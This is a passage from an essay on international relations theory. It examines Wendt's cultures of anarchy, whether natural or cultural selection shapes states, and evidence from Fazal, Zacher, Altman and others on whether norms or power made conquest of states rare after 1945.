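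Later events also make the American attitude look less settled. In January 2025 president-elect Donald Trump declined to rule out using military force to gain control of Greenland and the Panama Canal, and he spoke of using "economic force" to join Canada to the United States. Denmark would lose territory but still exist if it lost Greenland, so an invasion would break the rules of friendship more clearly than those of rivalry. Absorbing Canada would end a sovereign state. These were only statements, but they show that one leader could open discussion of an option his predecessors had left aside.

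### How a state can need its enemy

It is easier to see how friends could regard their relationship as legitimate than how enemies could, because a state that destroyed its enemy would lose its own role as that state's enemy. Wendt answers that an interest in conquest differs from an interest in enmity, since conquest ends the relationship. But if two states are too strong to destroy each other, they may come to see the struggle as glorious in itself, and each then needs the other to carry it on. He suggests three ways this could happen.

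The most familiar example involves arms industries. A long arms race creates companies and military services that benefit from it, and they lobby the government to keep it going. Some scholars have argued that the American and Soviet militaries both benefited from the Cold War, so each had an interest in exaggerating the threat from the other and in aggressive behaviour that made the threat more real. But American military spending fell by nearly a third, after adjusting for inflation, between the late 1980s and the late 1990s. The arms lobby evidently depended on an enemy and could not produce a new one of the same size when it needed one.

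An enemy can also hold a group together. David Campbell argues that American leaders have periodically invented or exaggerated dangers, and that the nation defines itself partly by contrast with whatever threatens it. Mercer's work on group psychology adds a motive, because people can think better of their own country by comparing it with a worse one. Wendt notes that favouring one's own group does not by itself amount to hostility, but it makes enmity attractive where states already expect to treat one another as enemies.

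Wendt is more tentative about projection, an idea from the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein. A person who cannot control her own rage or self-hatred may attribute it to someone else, provoke them into acting it out, and then attack it in them. Howard Stein thought Americans had treated the Soviet Union this way, as an unruly part of themselves. Wendt admits it is hard to say what projection would mean for a state, or what evidence could refute it. He still thinks it might explain why people sometimes go to war with enthusiasm and fail to see how their own aggression keeps a conflict going.

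These mechanisms work only if the enemy survives. The most thoroughly cultural kind of enmity in Wendt's scheme therefore depends on neither side having the material power to destroy the other. Such enmity should be more common between evenly matched states than between a strong state and a weak one.

### Why shared ideas can be hard to change

Wendt argued in 1992 that states cannot leave a self-help system at will. In the book he adds that the difficulty depends on how deeply they have internalized its culture. States that behave as enemies only because others force them to will welcome a way out. But if officials, soldiers and voters have come to regard an enemy as part of their country's identity, a conciliatory offer will change little. Wendt uses this point against the realists, who believe that shared ideas have little influence on states and so ought to expect a change of culture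 to be easy.

By the same reasoning, the more peaceful cultures should last. Wendt thinks states will not slide back from friendship to rivalry, or from rivalry to enmity, without a large shock from outside the culture. He compares sovereignty to the right to vote, which democracies have almost never taken away, because people fight hard to keep it.

The history of voting is less reassuring. Southern US states took the vote from most of their Black citizens between about 1890 and 1908, a generation after they had gained it. Those citizens valued the right but were too weak to defend it. A weak state that relies on its neighbours' restraint could find itself in the same position.

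Smith also questions Wendt's claim that any change of structure will be progressive. If culture shapes states as strongly as Wendt thinks, it is hard to see how they would change the culture at all. The exception for shocks also makes the prediction hard to test, because it is wide enough to exclude the clearest counterexamples. Wendt regards the wars of Napoleon and Hitler as temporary returns to Hobbesian conditions, but he traces both to revolutions inside a state and so counts them as shocks.

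### Does Waltz's theory assume a Lockean world?

Wendt also argues that neorealism describes a Lockean world while using the tough language of a Hobbesian one. Waltz compares the states system to a market, where police and courts stop firms from attacking their competitors. He observes that modern states seldom die. He assumes that states want security more than power, which would make little sense if they thought their neighbours wanted to conquer them. He also expects states to balance one another, whereas Wendt expects states that see each other as enemies to keep conquering until few are left.

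Ancient China supports this argument. In the Warring States period, several large kingdoms with no government above them fought one another with few limits, and alliances against the strongest, Qin, kept breaking up. Qin conquered its last six competitors between 230 and 221 BC, so the result was an empire instead of a lasting balance of power.

Poland is a harder case for Wendt. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it in three stages between 1772 and 1795, well within the period he regards as Lockean. They did so partly to preserve the balance of power among themselves. Balancing therefore helped destroy a recognised state, although Wendt argues that it works best where states respect one another's sovereignty.

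A realist can also accept Wendt's description of the modern world and reject his explanation. States might leave one another alone because strong defences, nuclear weapons or hostile coalitions make conquest too difficult or dangerous. Wendt's grid allows for this by including a Lockean culture that rests on force. The low death rate therefore shows that Waltz's states behave like rivals, but not that they respect a norm. Wendt replies that force alone could not sustain such a culture for long if most powerful states wanted to overturn it. That is plausible, but those states might hold back out of self-interest rather than because they think restraint is right.

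The argument is strongest where it concerns the market, because Waltz chose that comparison himself and firms without any law would have to protect themselves as well as attract customers. It has less force against Mearsheimer, who expects great powers to look for chances to gain power and to suspect others of doing the same.

### Are three cultures too tidy?

Many relations between states do not fit a single label. Suganami (2002), in *On Wendt's philosophy*, finds it plausible that states could come to identify with one another as Wendt suggests, but objects that Wendt largely leaves out inequality of power and cultural diversity. In the nineteenth century, for example, European governments mostly respected one another's sovereignty while they conquered most of Africa, so a single label would describe only part of that system's behaviour.

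Wendt's partial answer is that Lockean rules protect only states recognised as members. European governments admitted only states that met a "standard of civilization", which required a government organised like their own. An African kingdom could govern its territory effectively and still have no rights that Europeans recognised.

Wendt offers the cultures as ideal types, simplified models to compare with real cases, and does not claim that they cover every possibility. He also allows that different regions can have different cultures, and that one state can accept a norm more deeply than its neighbour does. North and South Korea can therefore be enemies in a mostly Lockean world. This is a reasonable way to use ideal types, but each exception makes the scheme less predictive.

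Smith objects that Wendt takes the identity of each state as given and ignores the domestic arguments that form it. Germany had much the same territory and neighbours in 1934 as in 1932, but a new government with very different aims. Wendt can say that this government rejected the Lockean culture, but his types of culture do not explain why it came to power. Like Waltz, he wants to explain the system of states rather than the policy of any one state.

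Stephen Krasner, in *Sovereignty*, doubts that states internalize norms as deeply as Wendt supposes. He argues that rulers care mainly about staying in power and have often violated long-standing norms, a pattern he calls organized hypocrisy. After the First World War, for example, the victors made Poland sign a treaty that protected its minorities, although in principle a sovereign state decides how to treat its own citizens.

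Violations like this are evidence of how deeply states have internalized a norm. If rulers break a norm whenever it suits them, they follow it out of self-interest at most. But the minorities treaty limited the Polish government's power at home without abolishing Poland. States might interfere freely in one another's affairs and still think it wrong to abolish one another, so their hypocrisy about interference doesn't show how deeply they hold the norm against conquest.

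## How does a culture of anarchy change selection among states?

In *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt asks how states come to regard one another as enemies, rivals or friends. He argues that a norm against abolishing other states would matter for Waltz's theory even if governments broke every other rule of sovereignty. Waltz's mechanism of competition depends on states failing, and if nearly every state keeps its independence however it behaves, competition cannot eliminate the trusting ones.

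Wendt thinks such a trait can spread in two ways. In natural selection, states without the trait die out and states with it take their place. In cultural selection, states acquire the trait from one another by imitation or learning, and no state has to die. These correspond roughly to Waltz's competition and socialization. Wendt changed the names because Waltz's words suggest that competition is always hostile and socialization always friendly, but he thinks either kind of selection can be hostile or friendly.

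Selection also requires differences among states. Waltz writes that states are self-regarding before they first deal with one another, and Wendt objects that natural selection could not then explain their egoism. Selection can favour egoists only if some states are less egoistic than others, just as it cannot favour states with territory when every state has one. Wendt expects such differences to arise from domestic change and from leaders' choices. They last because governments commit themselves to an identity and build institutions around it.

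### Why early anarchies favoured aggressors

Wendt concedes much to the realists about the distant past. People tend to favour their own group, so the first states probably leaned towards self-interest, and no institutions restrained them. If a few states became aggressive for domestic reasons, they would prosper at the expense of the rest. Over time the whole population would resemble its most self-interested members, which Wendt compares to one bad apple spoiling the barrel.

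As evidence, Wendt cites a fall from 600,000 political units in 1000 BC to about 200 today, relying on a 1978 estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro. He infers that many of the units that disappeared were worse at power politics than their neighbours.

The estimate is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The world had perhaps 50 million people in 1000 BC, so the average unit would have had about eighty members, and most of the 600,000 must have been villages or bands. A village can lose its independence through famine, marriage or an agreement with a stronger neighbour, as well as through conquest. We also can't tell from the count whether the survivors were more aggressive than the others or simply larger or better placed. And the decline from 600,000 units to 200 over three thousand years was slow, with an average net loss of about one unit in 375 each year.

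### How survival became easy

The political scientist Timothy McKeown pointed out in 1986 that natural selection works only where survival is difficult. Wendt argues that survival is plainly not difficult for modern states. He dates the change from 1648, the conventional start of the modern states system. Since then, the death rate among states in the system has fallen dramatically, although wars continued and some states remained far stronger than others. Small states have thrived. Germany and Japan took enormous risks in the Second World War and lost, but both were soon prosperous, self-governing countries again.

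Wendt attributes the low death rate of modern states to recognised sovereignty, which protects the weak from the strong. He thinks states also survive partly because they are harder to kill than people, but this does not explain why weak states survive among strong ones, why victors restore the states they defeat, or why modern states die less often than earlier ones did.

That survival is easy for states and that sovereignty made it easy are separate claims, and the objection to Waltz needs them for different purposes. As Wendt says, if survival is easy, natural selection has little effect on states' identities, whatever made survival easy. Nuclear weapons or strong defences could weaken natural selection just as well as a norm could. But the claim that selection pressure depends on how states regard one another requires sovereignty to be at least part of the reason survival is easy.

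### An example with death rates

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the death rate matters. Suppose that half of all states are competitive. Each year, 0.5 per cent of the competitive states and 1 per cent of the others die. The new states that replace them are competitive in the same proportion as the survivors.

The ratio of competitive states to others then grows each year by a factor of 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. For the competitive share to rise from 50 to 90 per cent, the ratio has to rise from 1 to 9, which takes ln 9 / ln(0.995/0.99) years, or about 440.

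If both death rates were ten times lower, competitive states would still be half as likely to die as the others, but the same change would take about 4,400 years. The speed depends on the difference between the two death rates, which would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points.

A small amount of learning sharpens the contrast. Suppose one competitive state in a thousand gives up the trait each year, perhaps because a new government sees the world differently. At the higher death rates, selection outweighs this loss until about 80 per cent of states are competitive, and the share settles there. At the lower death rates, selection is always too weak to offset the loss, so the trait slowly disappears.

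| Yearly death rates | No learning | One competitive state in 1,000 gives up the trait each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% competitive, 1% others | 90% competitive after about 440 years | Share settles near 80% |
| 0.05% competitive, 0.1% others | 90% competitive after about 4,400 years | Share falls towards zero |

Wendt's position is strongest when few states die, because even a weak tendency to learn then determines what states are like in the long run.

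The example favors Waltz by assuming that new states resemble the survivors. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, and most of the new members were colonies that became independent without first competing successfully against other states. If half of all new states were competitive regardless of what the survivors were like, the competitive share could never rise above two-thirds at either set of death rates.

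A realist could reply that selection happened long ago, when survival was harder, and that today's states are descended from the survivors. Rendall, who wants to repair Waltz's theory, does not accept this defence. States can lose their ancestors' competitive habits, and if survival is now easy, nothing removes the states that do. The defence also assumes that much the same traits have helped states to survive for centuries.

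The average death rate can be misleading, though, because states tend to die in waves. As Rendall notes, the legal scholar John Setear found long quiet periods broken by many deaths around the Franco-Prussian War and the Second World War. One such decade might produce as much selection as several quiet centuries. But Setear also doubts that these waves select for good policy. Germany conquered Belgium and Norway in 1940 but left Switzerland and Sweden alone, and it is hard to believe that Swiss and Swedish policy had been so much wiser. If location decides which states die, even a severe wave does little to spread a competitive identity.

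### Imitation and learning

Cultural selection can work much faster. If 2 per cent of the non-competitive states in the example copied the competitive ones each year, the competitive share would rise from 50 to 90 per cent in about 80 years, even if no state died. Wendt thinks imitation may have mattered more than extinction even in early anarchies. A government that saw a peaceful neighbour fall could decide to arm before it was attacked itself.

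Imitation of this kind still depends partly on danger, but a few alarming cases are enough to prompt it. Three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the German chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special fund of 100 billion euros for the armed forces. Finland and Sweden gave up long traditions of staying outside military alliances and joined NATO. All three countries made these changes although no state had died. A realist can therefore fairly say that states still learn to compete from other states' misfortunes, even when the death rate is low.

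States also copy one another when no danger is involved. Wendt cites work by the sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues, who found that states became more alike in the late twentieth century without any material incentive linked to their survival. This is good evidence that imitation can occur without elimination. It is less clear that states which copy one another's institutions also change how they regard one another.

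Wendt's other mechanism is social learning. In simple learning, a state finds better ways to get what it already wants, while complex learning also changes what it wants and how it sees itself. He expects states to see themselves partly as others treat them. In his story of Ego and Alter, two strangers learn what to expect from each other. When Ego chooses a role, it also assigns one to Alter, because a trader needs someone to trade with and a conqueror needs someone to conquer. If Ego treats Alter as an object to use, Alter concludes that Ego grants it no rights and starts to look after only itself.

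States that begin by assuming the worst of each other can therefore make it come true. They may still understand each other very well. Wendt distinguishes the ability to see oneself through another's eyes from sympathy. Enemies need this ability as much as friends do, since each has to anticipate the other's next move.

Power affects who learns from whom. Karl Deutsch, who developed the idea of a security community, described power as "the ability to afford not to learn". A strong state can reward others for accepting its view of the relationship and punish them for resisting it, so shared ideas tend to develop in the direction the stronger side prefers. Material strength therefore plays a large part in cultural selection. This matters for the objection because, if the strongest states are aggressive, they will have more influence than other states over what all states learn.

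### Who decides what counts as success?

States imitate those they consider successful, and Wendt argues that shared standards define success. In American society it is hard to define material success without mentioning money, but in medieval Europe a virtuous life often mattered more, and many people thought those who made money were crude. States have changed their standards too. Rulers once won glory by conquering their neighbours, but now risk being treated as outlaws for it.

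Colonies followed this pattern. Around 1900 an overseas empire was a mark of a great power, and Germany, Italy and Japan all acquired one, partly to match Britain and France. In 1960 the UN General Assembly called for a speedy end to colonialism, with 89 states in favour, nine abstaining and none against. Within two generations, colonies had gone from a sign of a state's success to something it had to justify. The cost of holding colonies had also risen, so the vote does not prove that the standard of success changed on its own. Still, the colonial powers abstained rather than vote against the resolution.

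Shared standards can spread aggression as easily as restraint. Once war brings prestige, states have a reason to imitate warlike neighbours even when their survival does not require it. Wendt openly acknowledges this possibility, which means his argument cannot guarantee peace. When natural selection is weak, what states become depends more on what they learn, and they may learn to be enemies.

China is an example of how a belief in struggle can spread in this way. Japan defeated China in 1895, and three years later the scholar Yan Fu published a Chinese version of a book on evolution by the English biologist Thomas Huxley. Yan and other reformers, including Kang Youwei and Liang Qichao, applied the idea of a struggle for existence to nations. According to *How can you help us Mr Darwin*, a study of these ideas, the accompanying sense of humiliation by foreigners became a lasting part of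 Chinese identity and fuelled nationalism and a desire to regain China's former standing.

The study traces an influence on Chinese foreign policy up to the present, but that influence is hard to establish, because a large country with memories of invasion might seek strength even if social theory had no effect on its leaders. The episode still fits Wendt's account well, because China was never eliminated and replaced by a more competitive state. Its thinkers learned from defeat, and the ideas they took up included a theory of selection among nations.

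### Survival is easy, but staying on top is hard

Rendall accepts that few states die and concludes that Waltz was wrong about what competition selects for. Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive with very different policies, but becoming and remaining a great power is much harder than surviving. Great powers also do the most to shape world politics. Rendall compares them to giant firms like Walmart, which define the market even though corner shops outnumber them. The traits that matter are therefore those that make a state a great power and keep it one.

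He therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations, including its chances of remaining a great power and of being copied. A state can pass on its traits by founding colonies, which he calls having babies, or by attracting imitators, which he calls having students. Students matter more, since the United States, once a group of British colonies, is the only clear case of a great power's offspring becoming a great power.

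Influence in this sense differs from power. Between the world wars the United States had far more power than influence, because it often chose not to use its strength. A state can also influence others without meaning to, so the theory does not require leaders to seek influence consciously, only that states that rise to the top and stay there behave as if they were seeking it.

What makes a state influential may make it less safe. Sweden dropped out of the competition among great powers after the seventeenth century and had three fairly quiet centuries. Prussia kept competing, became the core of a united Germany, and fought a long series of struggles that ended in two lost world wars and partition. A government that wanted safety should have copied Sweden, but Prussia and Germany had far more effect on everyone else. Safety was evidently not the main concern of the German general Helmuth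 von Moltke the younger, who complained in 1911 that if Germany did not take a stronger line over Morocco, it would "make money without interference and develop into ninnies".

Another invented example of this kind of selection starts with 100 cautious states and 100 bold ones. Of the cautious states, 98 survive and 2 become great powers. Of the bold states, only 80 survive, but 10 become great powers. Most of the survivors are cautious, and caution is clearly the better policy for a state that wants to last, yet 10 of the 12 great powers are bold. Rendall compares the great powers to gamblers at a casino's top tables, who are all willing to stake a lot.

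Ideas are important in this theory. Rendall counts coal, steel, institutions and beliefs among the traits that make states influential, including the belief that a country has a mission to expand. Leaders may hold such beliefs sincerely. The economist Joseph Schumpeter remarked that a seventh-century Arab warrior would have said he fought because God and the Prophet willed it. The same belief can raise a state's influence for a decade and later destroy it. Extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilise for war in the 1930s and later helped bring about their defeat.

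If this reply is right, the low death rate of states no longer supports Wendt. A state's standing can depend heavily on competitive traits even when its survival does not, so selection pressure among great powers may be strong even if hardly any states die. Wendt's own remarks about power strengthen the reply, because more states learn from the influential ones. A few expansionist great powers could teach competition to many states that would otherwise have left one another alone.

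But how a state becomes a leading power also depends on what other states accept. Rendall grants that Germany today influences Europe mainly without military means, as Metternich's Austria did in the nineteenth century. China's rise after 1978 relied mostly on trade and investment, under leaders who advised keeping a low profile. Rendall could answer that China owed its size to earlier conquests and has become more assertive as it has grown stronger. But if states can gain influence through trade in one period and through conquest in another, competition for influence does not always select for aggression. Wendt can still claim that shared standards of success help determine which traits it does select for.

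The theory is also hard to test. Rendall argues that it is not circular, because fitness is a tendency rather than a result. A fast gazelle is fitter than a slow one even if a lion happens to catch the fast one. Biologists can time many gazelles, but there have seldom been more than eight great powers at once, and each rose in unusual circumstances, so it is hard to tell a fit state from a lucky one.

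### What voters select for

States often combine against aggressors, but if boldness brings influence, more of them should join the aggressors in the hope of sharing the gains. Rendall explains this with multilevel selection, the idea in biology that competition takes place within groups as well as between them. A firm does better if its employees work long hours for low pay, but an employee who puts himself first may do better than his colleagues. Leaders face a similar conflict, because what helps their state abroad may make them lose their position at home.

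His example from antiquity is Nicias, who commanded the Athenian expedition to Sicily. When the campaign was failing in 413 BC, Nicias kept his army there because he would rather risk being killed by the enemy than be unjustly condemned by the Athenians. He had good reason to fear the voters, but his decision to stay led to the destruction of Athens's army.

Nationalism shows how the two levels can conflict or reinforce each other. The French Revolution made it clear that nationalism strengthened armies, but European monarchs were wary of it because it threatened their right to rule. By the late nineteenth century, governments had learned to use it. Nationalist policies then brought influence abroad and support at home, which Rendall links to the intense competition that led to the world wars.

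Rendall thinks the spread of democracy has since made domestic selection favour security. Voters lose money and lives in wars, and most people care more about keeping what they have than gaining more. Politicians who share these preferences tend to win elections. Waltz expected states that showed such restraint to lose out to their competitors, but Rendall compares democracies to firms that their workers own and manage. These firms put jobs ahead of profit and often survive for decades, apparently because workers with a share in the firm put more effort into it and need less supervision. The Western democracies likewise competed less hard than the Soviet Union during the Cold War, but they had a much larger economic base.

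On this account, domestic politics could explain the peace in most of Europe without a culture shared among states. Wendt could still treat democracy as one of the domestic changes that give rise to new identities. But if identity matters, voters should be more willing to fight a country they see as an enemy than an equally strong one they don't, whereas voters who simply want security should be about equally reluctant to fight either.

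American history supports Wendt on this point. The United States went to war with Iraq in 1991 and 2003 but has not fought Canada for more than a century, although it could defeat either. Rendall accepts that democracies will fight when the opponent is weak or when voters believe their security requires it. That is consistent with the wars against Iraq, but Canada is also weak, so the explanation has to include whom voters see as a threat. Rendall's history of nationalism also supports Wendt, because popular politics rewarded rivalry in one period and restraint in another.

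The United States poses another problem for Rendall because it is a democracy, yet he thinks its foreign policy has been more expansionist than its security requires, citing NATO's enlargement. He can say that competition between states outweighs domestic competition in this case, but the theory would be stronger if it specified beforehand which kind of competition will prevail.

### Could conquest have put an end to itself?

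Shiping Tang gives natural selection a larger role in the history of restraint than Wendt or Rendall does. In *Social evolution of international politics*, Tang (2010) tries to settle a dispute among realists. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer hold that states benefit from seizing chances to expand. Defensive realists such as the political scientist Robert Jervis hold that restraint usually makes a state safer. Tang argues that each side is right about a different period, because the system evolved from Mearsheimer's world into Jervis's.

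In his account, the change came from within the system. Early states had to conquer others or risk being conquered. Each conquest left fewer and larger states, which were harder to conquer because they had more people, land and wealth to resist with. Would-be conquerors failed more often and lost more when they failed. The surviving states learned that conquest was a poor way to become safe, and norms such as sovereignty could spread because states had less reason to break them.

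Tang and Wendt therefore agree that anarchy once favoured aggressors and later stopped doing so, but they disagree about why. Wendt thinks survival became easy largely because states recognised one another's sovereignty. In Tang's history, the elimination of states came first and made it possible for the remaining states to benefit from restraint. If Tang is right, Wendt can still say that natural selection explains little about states' identities today, but the sovereignty norm he relies on would be largely a product of earlier natural selection, and its survival would depend on conquest remaining difficult. Rendall describes a similar direction of change to Tang's but attributes it to democratic politics, not the growth of states.

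Ancient China, like Europe, went from many small states to a few large ones, but Qin then conquered the rest. Larger states are harder to conquer, but the largest also has more soldiers to attack with. It can deal with its opponents one at a time and reform its army and administration faster than they do. Napoleon or Hitler might have done the same in Europe, so the shrinking number of states cannot by itself explain why restraint became advantageous there.

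Tang's mechanism also works better for large states than for small ones. Luxembourg has less than a tenth of the territory of the Kingdom of Hanover, which Prussia annexed in 1866. Germany occupied Luxembourg in both world wars, and each time the victors let it keep its independence, which its own size cannot explain.

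## Have norms or power made the conquest of states rare?

Wendt claims that states now seldom die and that recognised sovereignty is the reason. The first claim is easier to check than the second, although the number of dead states depends on how scholars define death.

### How often do states die?

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has done much of the counting of state deaths. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Annexation causes this, and occupation without annexation can too. By this definition, a state died about every three years between 1816 and 1945, when the world had roughly a third as many states as today. At the same rate per state, today's world would lose about one state a year.

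Fazal (2004) had already reported in *State Death in the International System* that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945. The exceptions include North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's brief annexation of Kuwait in 1990. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq. Counting only annexations would exclude these occupations and make the decline look even steeper.

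About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back. Poland returned in 1918, 123 years after its neighbours had finished dividing it. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of such returns.

Her 2004 article also finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to die. Each rival has reason to fear that the other will take the buffer state first. Korea was in this position before Japan annexed it in 1910, after fighting wars with China and Russia. The pattern supports Waltz's view that rivalry under anarchy can destroy states. It also supports Setear's doubt that selection favours good policy, because a buffer state cannot change its location.

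### Fewer successful conquests

The political scientist Mark Zacher studied transfers of territory, whether or not a state died. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), he argues that coercive border changes declined markedly in the second half of the twentieth century. He defines the norm as a ban on using force to alter the boundaries between states. Goettlich's *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (2025) reprints Zacher's counts, from which the last two columns below can be calculated.

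| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that redistributed territory | Share | Redistributions per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 2.3 |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 5.7 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 2.2 |

For three centuries, about four in five territorial conflicts moved a border. After 1945 fewer than one in three did, though states fought over territory more often than before. The number of territorial redistributions per decade fell by more than half from its peak between 1918 and 1945, but only to about the level of the eighteenth century. Compared with the centuries before 1918, redistributions declined only relative to the number of conflicts or the number of states, which grew several times over after 1945.

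The figures therefore suggest that the norm did less to stop states from trying to take territory than to stop them from keeping it, but they cannot show why attempts failed. An attacker might give up territory because other governments refuse to accept the conquest, or because the defending army wins it back. The figures also count a disputed village the same as a whole province.

### Whole states and small pieces

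*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) uses new and more comprehensive data on conquest attempts. It finds that attempts to conquer entire states became rare after 1945, while attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Those studies had concluded that conquest virtually subsided after 1975.

Altman finds that the way states take land also changed. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, states have more often seized a small area quickly and tried to avoid a war over it, a tactic scholars call a fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. The tactic can fail, as it did when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Britain sent a fleet to retake them.

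Altman argues that if a norm against changing borders by force had made conquest rare, seizures of small and undefended places should also have declined, but they have not. He concludes that the constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war, and that the change in conquest is a result of war's decline, not its cause. He writes that most of the evidence that the norm suppressed conquest "withers under investigation with new data".

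This is a serious problem for Zacher but a smaller one for Wendt. Rivals in a Lockean culture may fight over a border as long as they do not abolish each other, so Wendt should expect frequent small seizures and rare eliminations. But Altman's explanation fits the same pattern, because trying to conquer a whole country is also the kind of aggression most likely to start a war.

States that would be easy to conquer without a war can help separate the two explanations. Nauru became independent in 1968 with fewer than 10,000 people and no army, and it has stayed independent. An attacker could have taken it with less fighting than many border disputes involve. Fear of war explains its survival only if other states would fight for Nauru, and they would have little reason to do so unless they cared about the rule against conquest. A realist can still answer that nobody has wanted Nauru enough to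 take it, and the same may be true of the Bahamas.

The motives behind small seizures also fit poorly with theories of competition. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that the land's material or ethnic value largely cannot explain why states seize it. Actors more often take it "to be seen seizing it", and officers who want to advance their careers are often behind the attempt. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, has data on 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024. The Dickey Center (2026) at Dartmouth College, where he once worked, summarises the motives it found as image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. If so, many of these seizures do little to make a state stronger or safer.

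### Does recognition protect a state?

The sociologist David Strang (1991) addressed this question most directly. He followed political entities from 1415 onwards and sorted them into three groups: those that European states recognised as sovereign, dependencies, and entities outside the system. Recognised states were far more likely to keep their independence than unrecognised ones, and Wendt relies on this result.

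But a state may be recognised because it is strong, in which case its strength would be what protected it. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and European governments treated it as a sovereign state largely because of that victory. It joined the League of Nations in 1923. Italy conquered it anyway in 1936, although several governments refused to recognise the conquest and Ethiopia regained its independence in 1941.

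Fazal's work on colonial expansion offers a better comparison. Many African and Asian rulers signed commercial treaties with Britain or France, and Indian rulers often saw these treaties as recognition of their statehood. But Britain did not open diplomatic missions in the Indian states, and invasion often followed. States in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted consulates and embassies from the colonial powers were more likely to survive. The comparison is still imperfect, since a government that plans to conquer a country has little reason to open an embassy there.

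The post-war record also favours recognition over power as the explanation. No member of the United Nations has permanently lost its independence through annexation. Most of the territories that stronger neighbours absorbed lacked general recognition as states. China took control of Tibet in 1950 and 1951, and Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, nine days after its leaders declared independence. In 2023 Azerbaijan took over Nagorno-Karabakh, which had governed itself for three decades although other states regarded it as part of Azerbaijan. Kuwait was about as weak as any of these, but it was a member of the United Nations, and a coalition restored its independence within seven months of Iraq's invasion.

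Douglas Lemke's *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) complicates this account. It compares sovereign states in the developing world with "territorial contenders", which control territory but are not recognized as sovereign states. Somaliland, which has governed itself since 1991, is an example. Lemke finds that death became less likely after 1945 only for the contenders. When he leaves out the developed world, he cannot replicate the earlier finding that the norm protects sovereign states.

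He calls the result anomalous, because norms of sovereignty are supposed to protect sovereigns. It may partly reflect small numbers. Most of the developing world was under colonial rule before 1945, so few sovereign states there could have died, and a fall from so few deaths is hard to detect. But the lower death rate among contenders needs an explanation that does not depend on recognition. States might have become reluctant to conquer anyone, or weak governments less able to crush breakaway regions. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reads the findings of Lemke's book as closer to the idea of a rule-based international society than to realism.

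### Restraint among empires

Many accounts date the norm against conquest to 1945, which makes its effect hard to separate from those of nuclear weapons and American dominance. Goettlich studies an earlier case and finds that European states took no territory by force from one another's formally established colonies between 1815 and 1914. In one standard list of wars between European powers, 4 of the 29 in the century before 1815 were over colonies, compared with none of the 18 in the century after.

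Colonial rivalry was intense in this period. Britain and Russia came close to war over Panjdeh in Central Asia in 1885, and British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, but both crises ended without a war. Goettlich attributes the restraint to law and to the same idea of civilisation that Europeans used to exclude African kingdoms. Nationalists could justify changing a border within Europe by claiming that it divided a people, but governments had no such argument about the border between two colonies.

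The case shows that states can restrain conquest without nuclear weapons or American enforcement, but it does not isolate the effect of law. Britain had the strongest navy for most of the century and could have cut a rival off from its overseas territories, which may have deterred conquest. The pattern also depends on counting only European states, since the United States took Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain in 1898. And the rule protected empires from one another while they eliminated African and Asian states, so it affected which states were eliminated more than whether any were.

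### Nuclear weapons, occupation, trade and American power

If nuclear weapons ended conquest, the change should have been greatest among nuclear powers and the allies they protect, and other states should have remained about as exposed as before. Tanzania's war with Uganda counts against this explanation. Ugandan troops occupied part of Tanzania in 1978. Tanzania invaded in return, drove the dictator Idi Amin from power in April 1979, and later withdrew. It annexed no territory, although it had captured Uganda's capital and faced no nuclear threat.

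Nuclear weapons help explain which aggressors other states punish. A coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991, but no coalition went to war to expel Russia from Ukraine. If only the norm against conquest mattered, we would expect similar treatment for both aggressors. Fazal points out that Russia is far stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons, and she argues that defending the norm is probably not worth a third world war.

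If states avoid conquest because occupation is difficult, they should avoid places where a large population will resist but still take places where few people live. Altman's data fit this well. But states should also avoid occupying countries they do not intend to annex, since resistance makes those occupations just as difficult. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, installed a friendly government and kept troops there for about a decade. According to Fazal, it claimed no territory beyond some disputed islands. The norm explains better than the difficulty of occupation why Vietnam occupied Cambodia without annexing it. Annexation might have provoked even more resistance, so that difficulty could still be part of the reason.

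Occupation can also be profitable. The political scientist Peter Liberman has shown that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial economies of Western Europe while it held them. Conquest lost much of its appeal after 1945, but ruthless conquerors had sometimes profited from it before then.

Growth in trade does not fit the timing of the decline in conquest. A country that can buy its neighbour's oil has less need to seize it, so if trade explained the decline, conquest should have fallen gradually as trade grew, and mainly among countries that traded heavily. But world trade was smaller relative to output in 1950 than in 1913, and by 1950 eliminations of states had already become rare. Fazal's colonial comparison also suggests that commercial ties alone gave weak states little protection.

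American power is the hardest explanation to separate from the norm against conquest, because the United States did much to establish that norm. In her 2007 book, *State Death*, Fazal argues that the United States imposed it globally and that it has largely prevented the violent takeover of states since 1945. The norm also suited American interests. By the time Woodrow Wilson promoted territorial integrity after the First World War, the United States had finished its own expansion across North America. After 1945 it was the strongest state in the system and had little wish to change existing borders.

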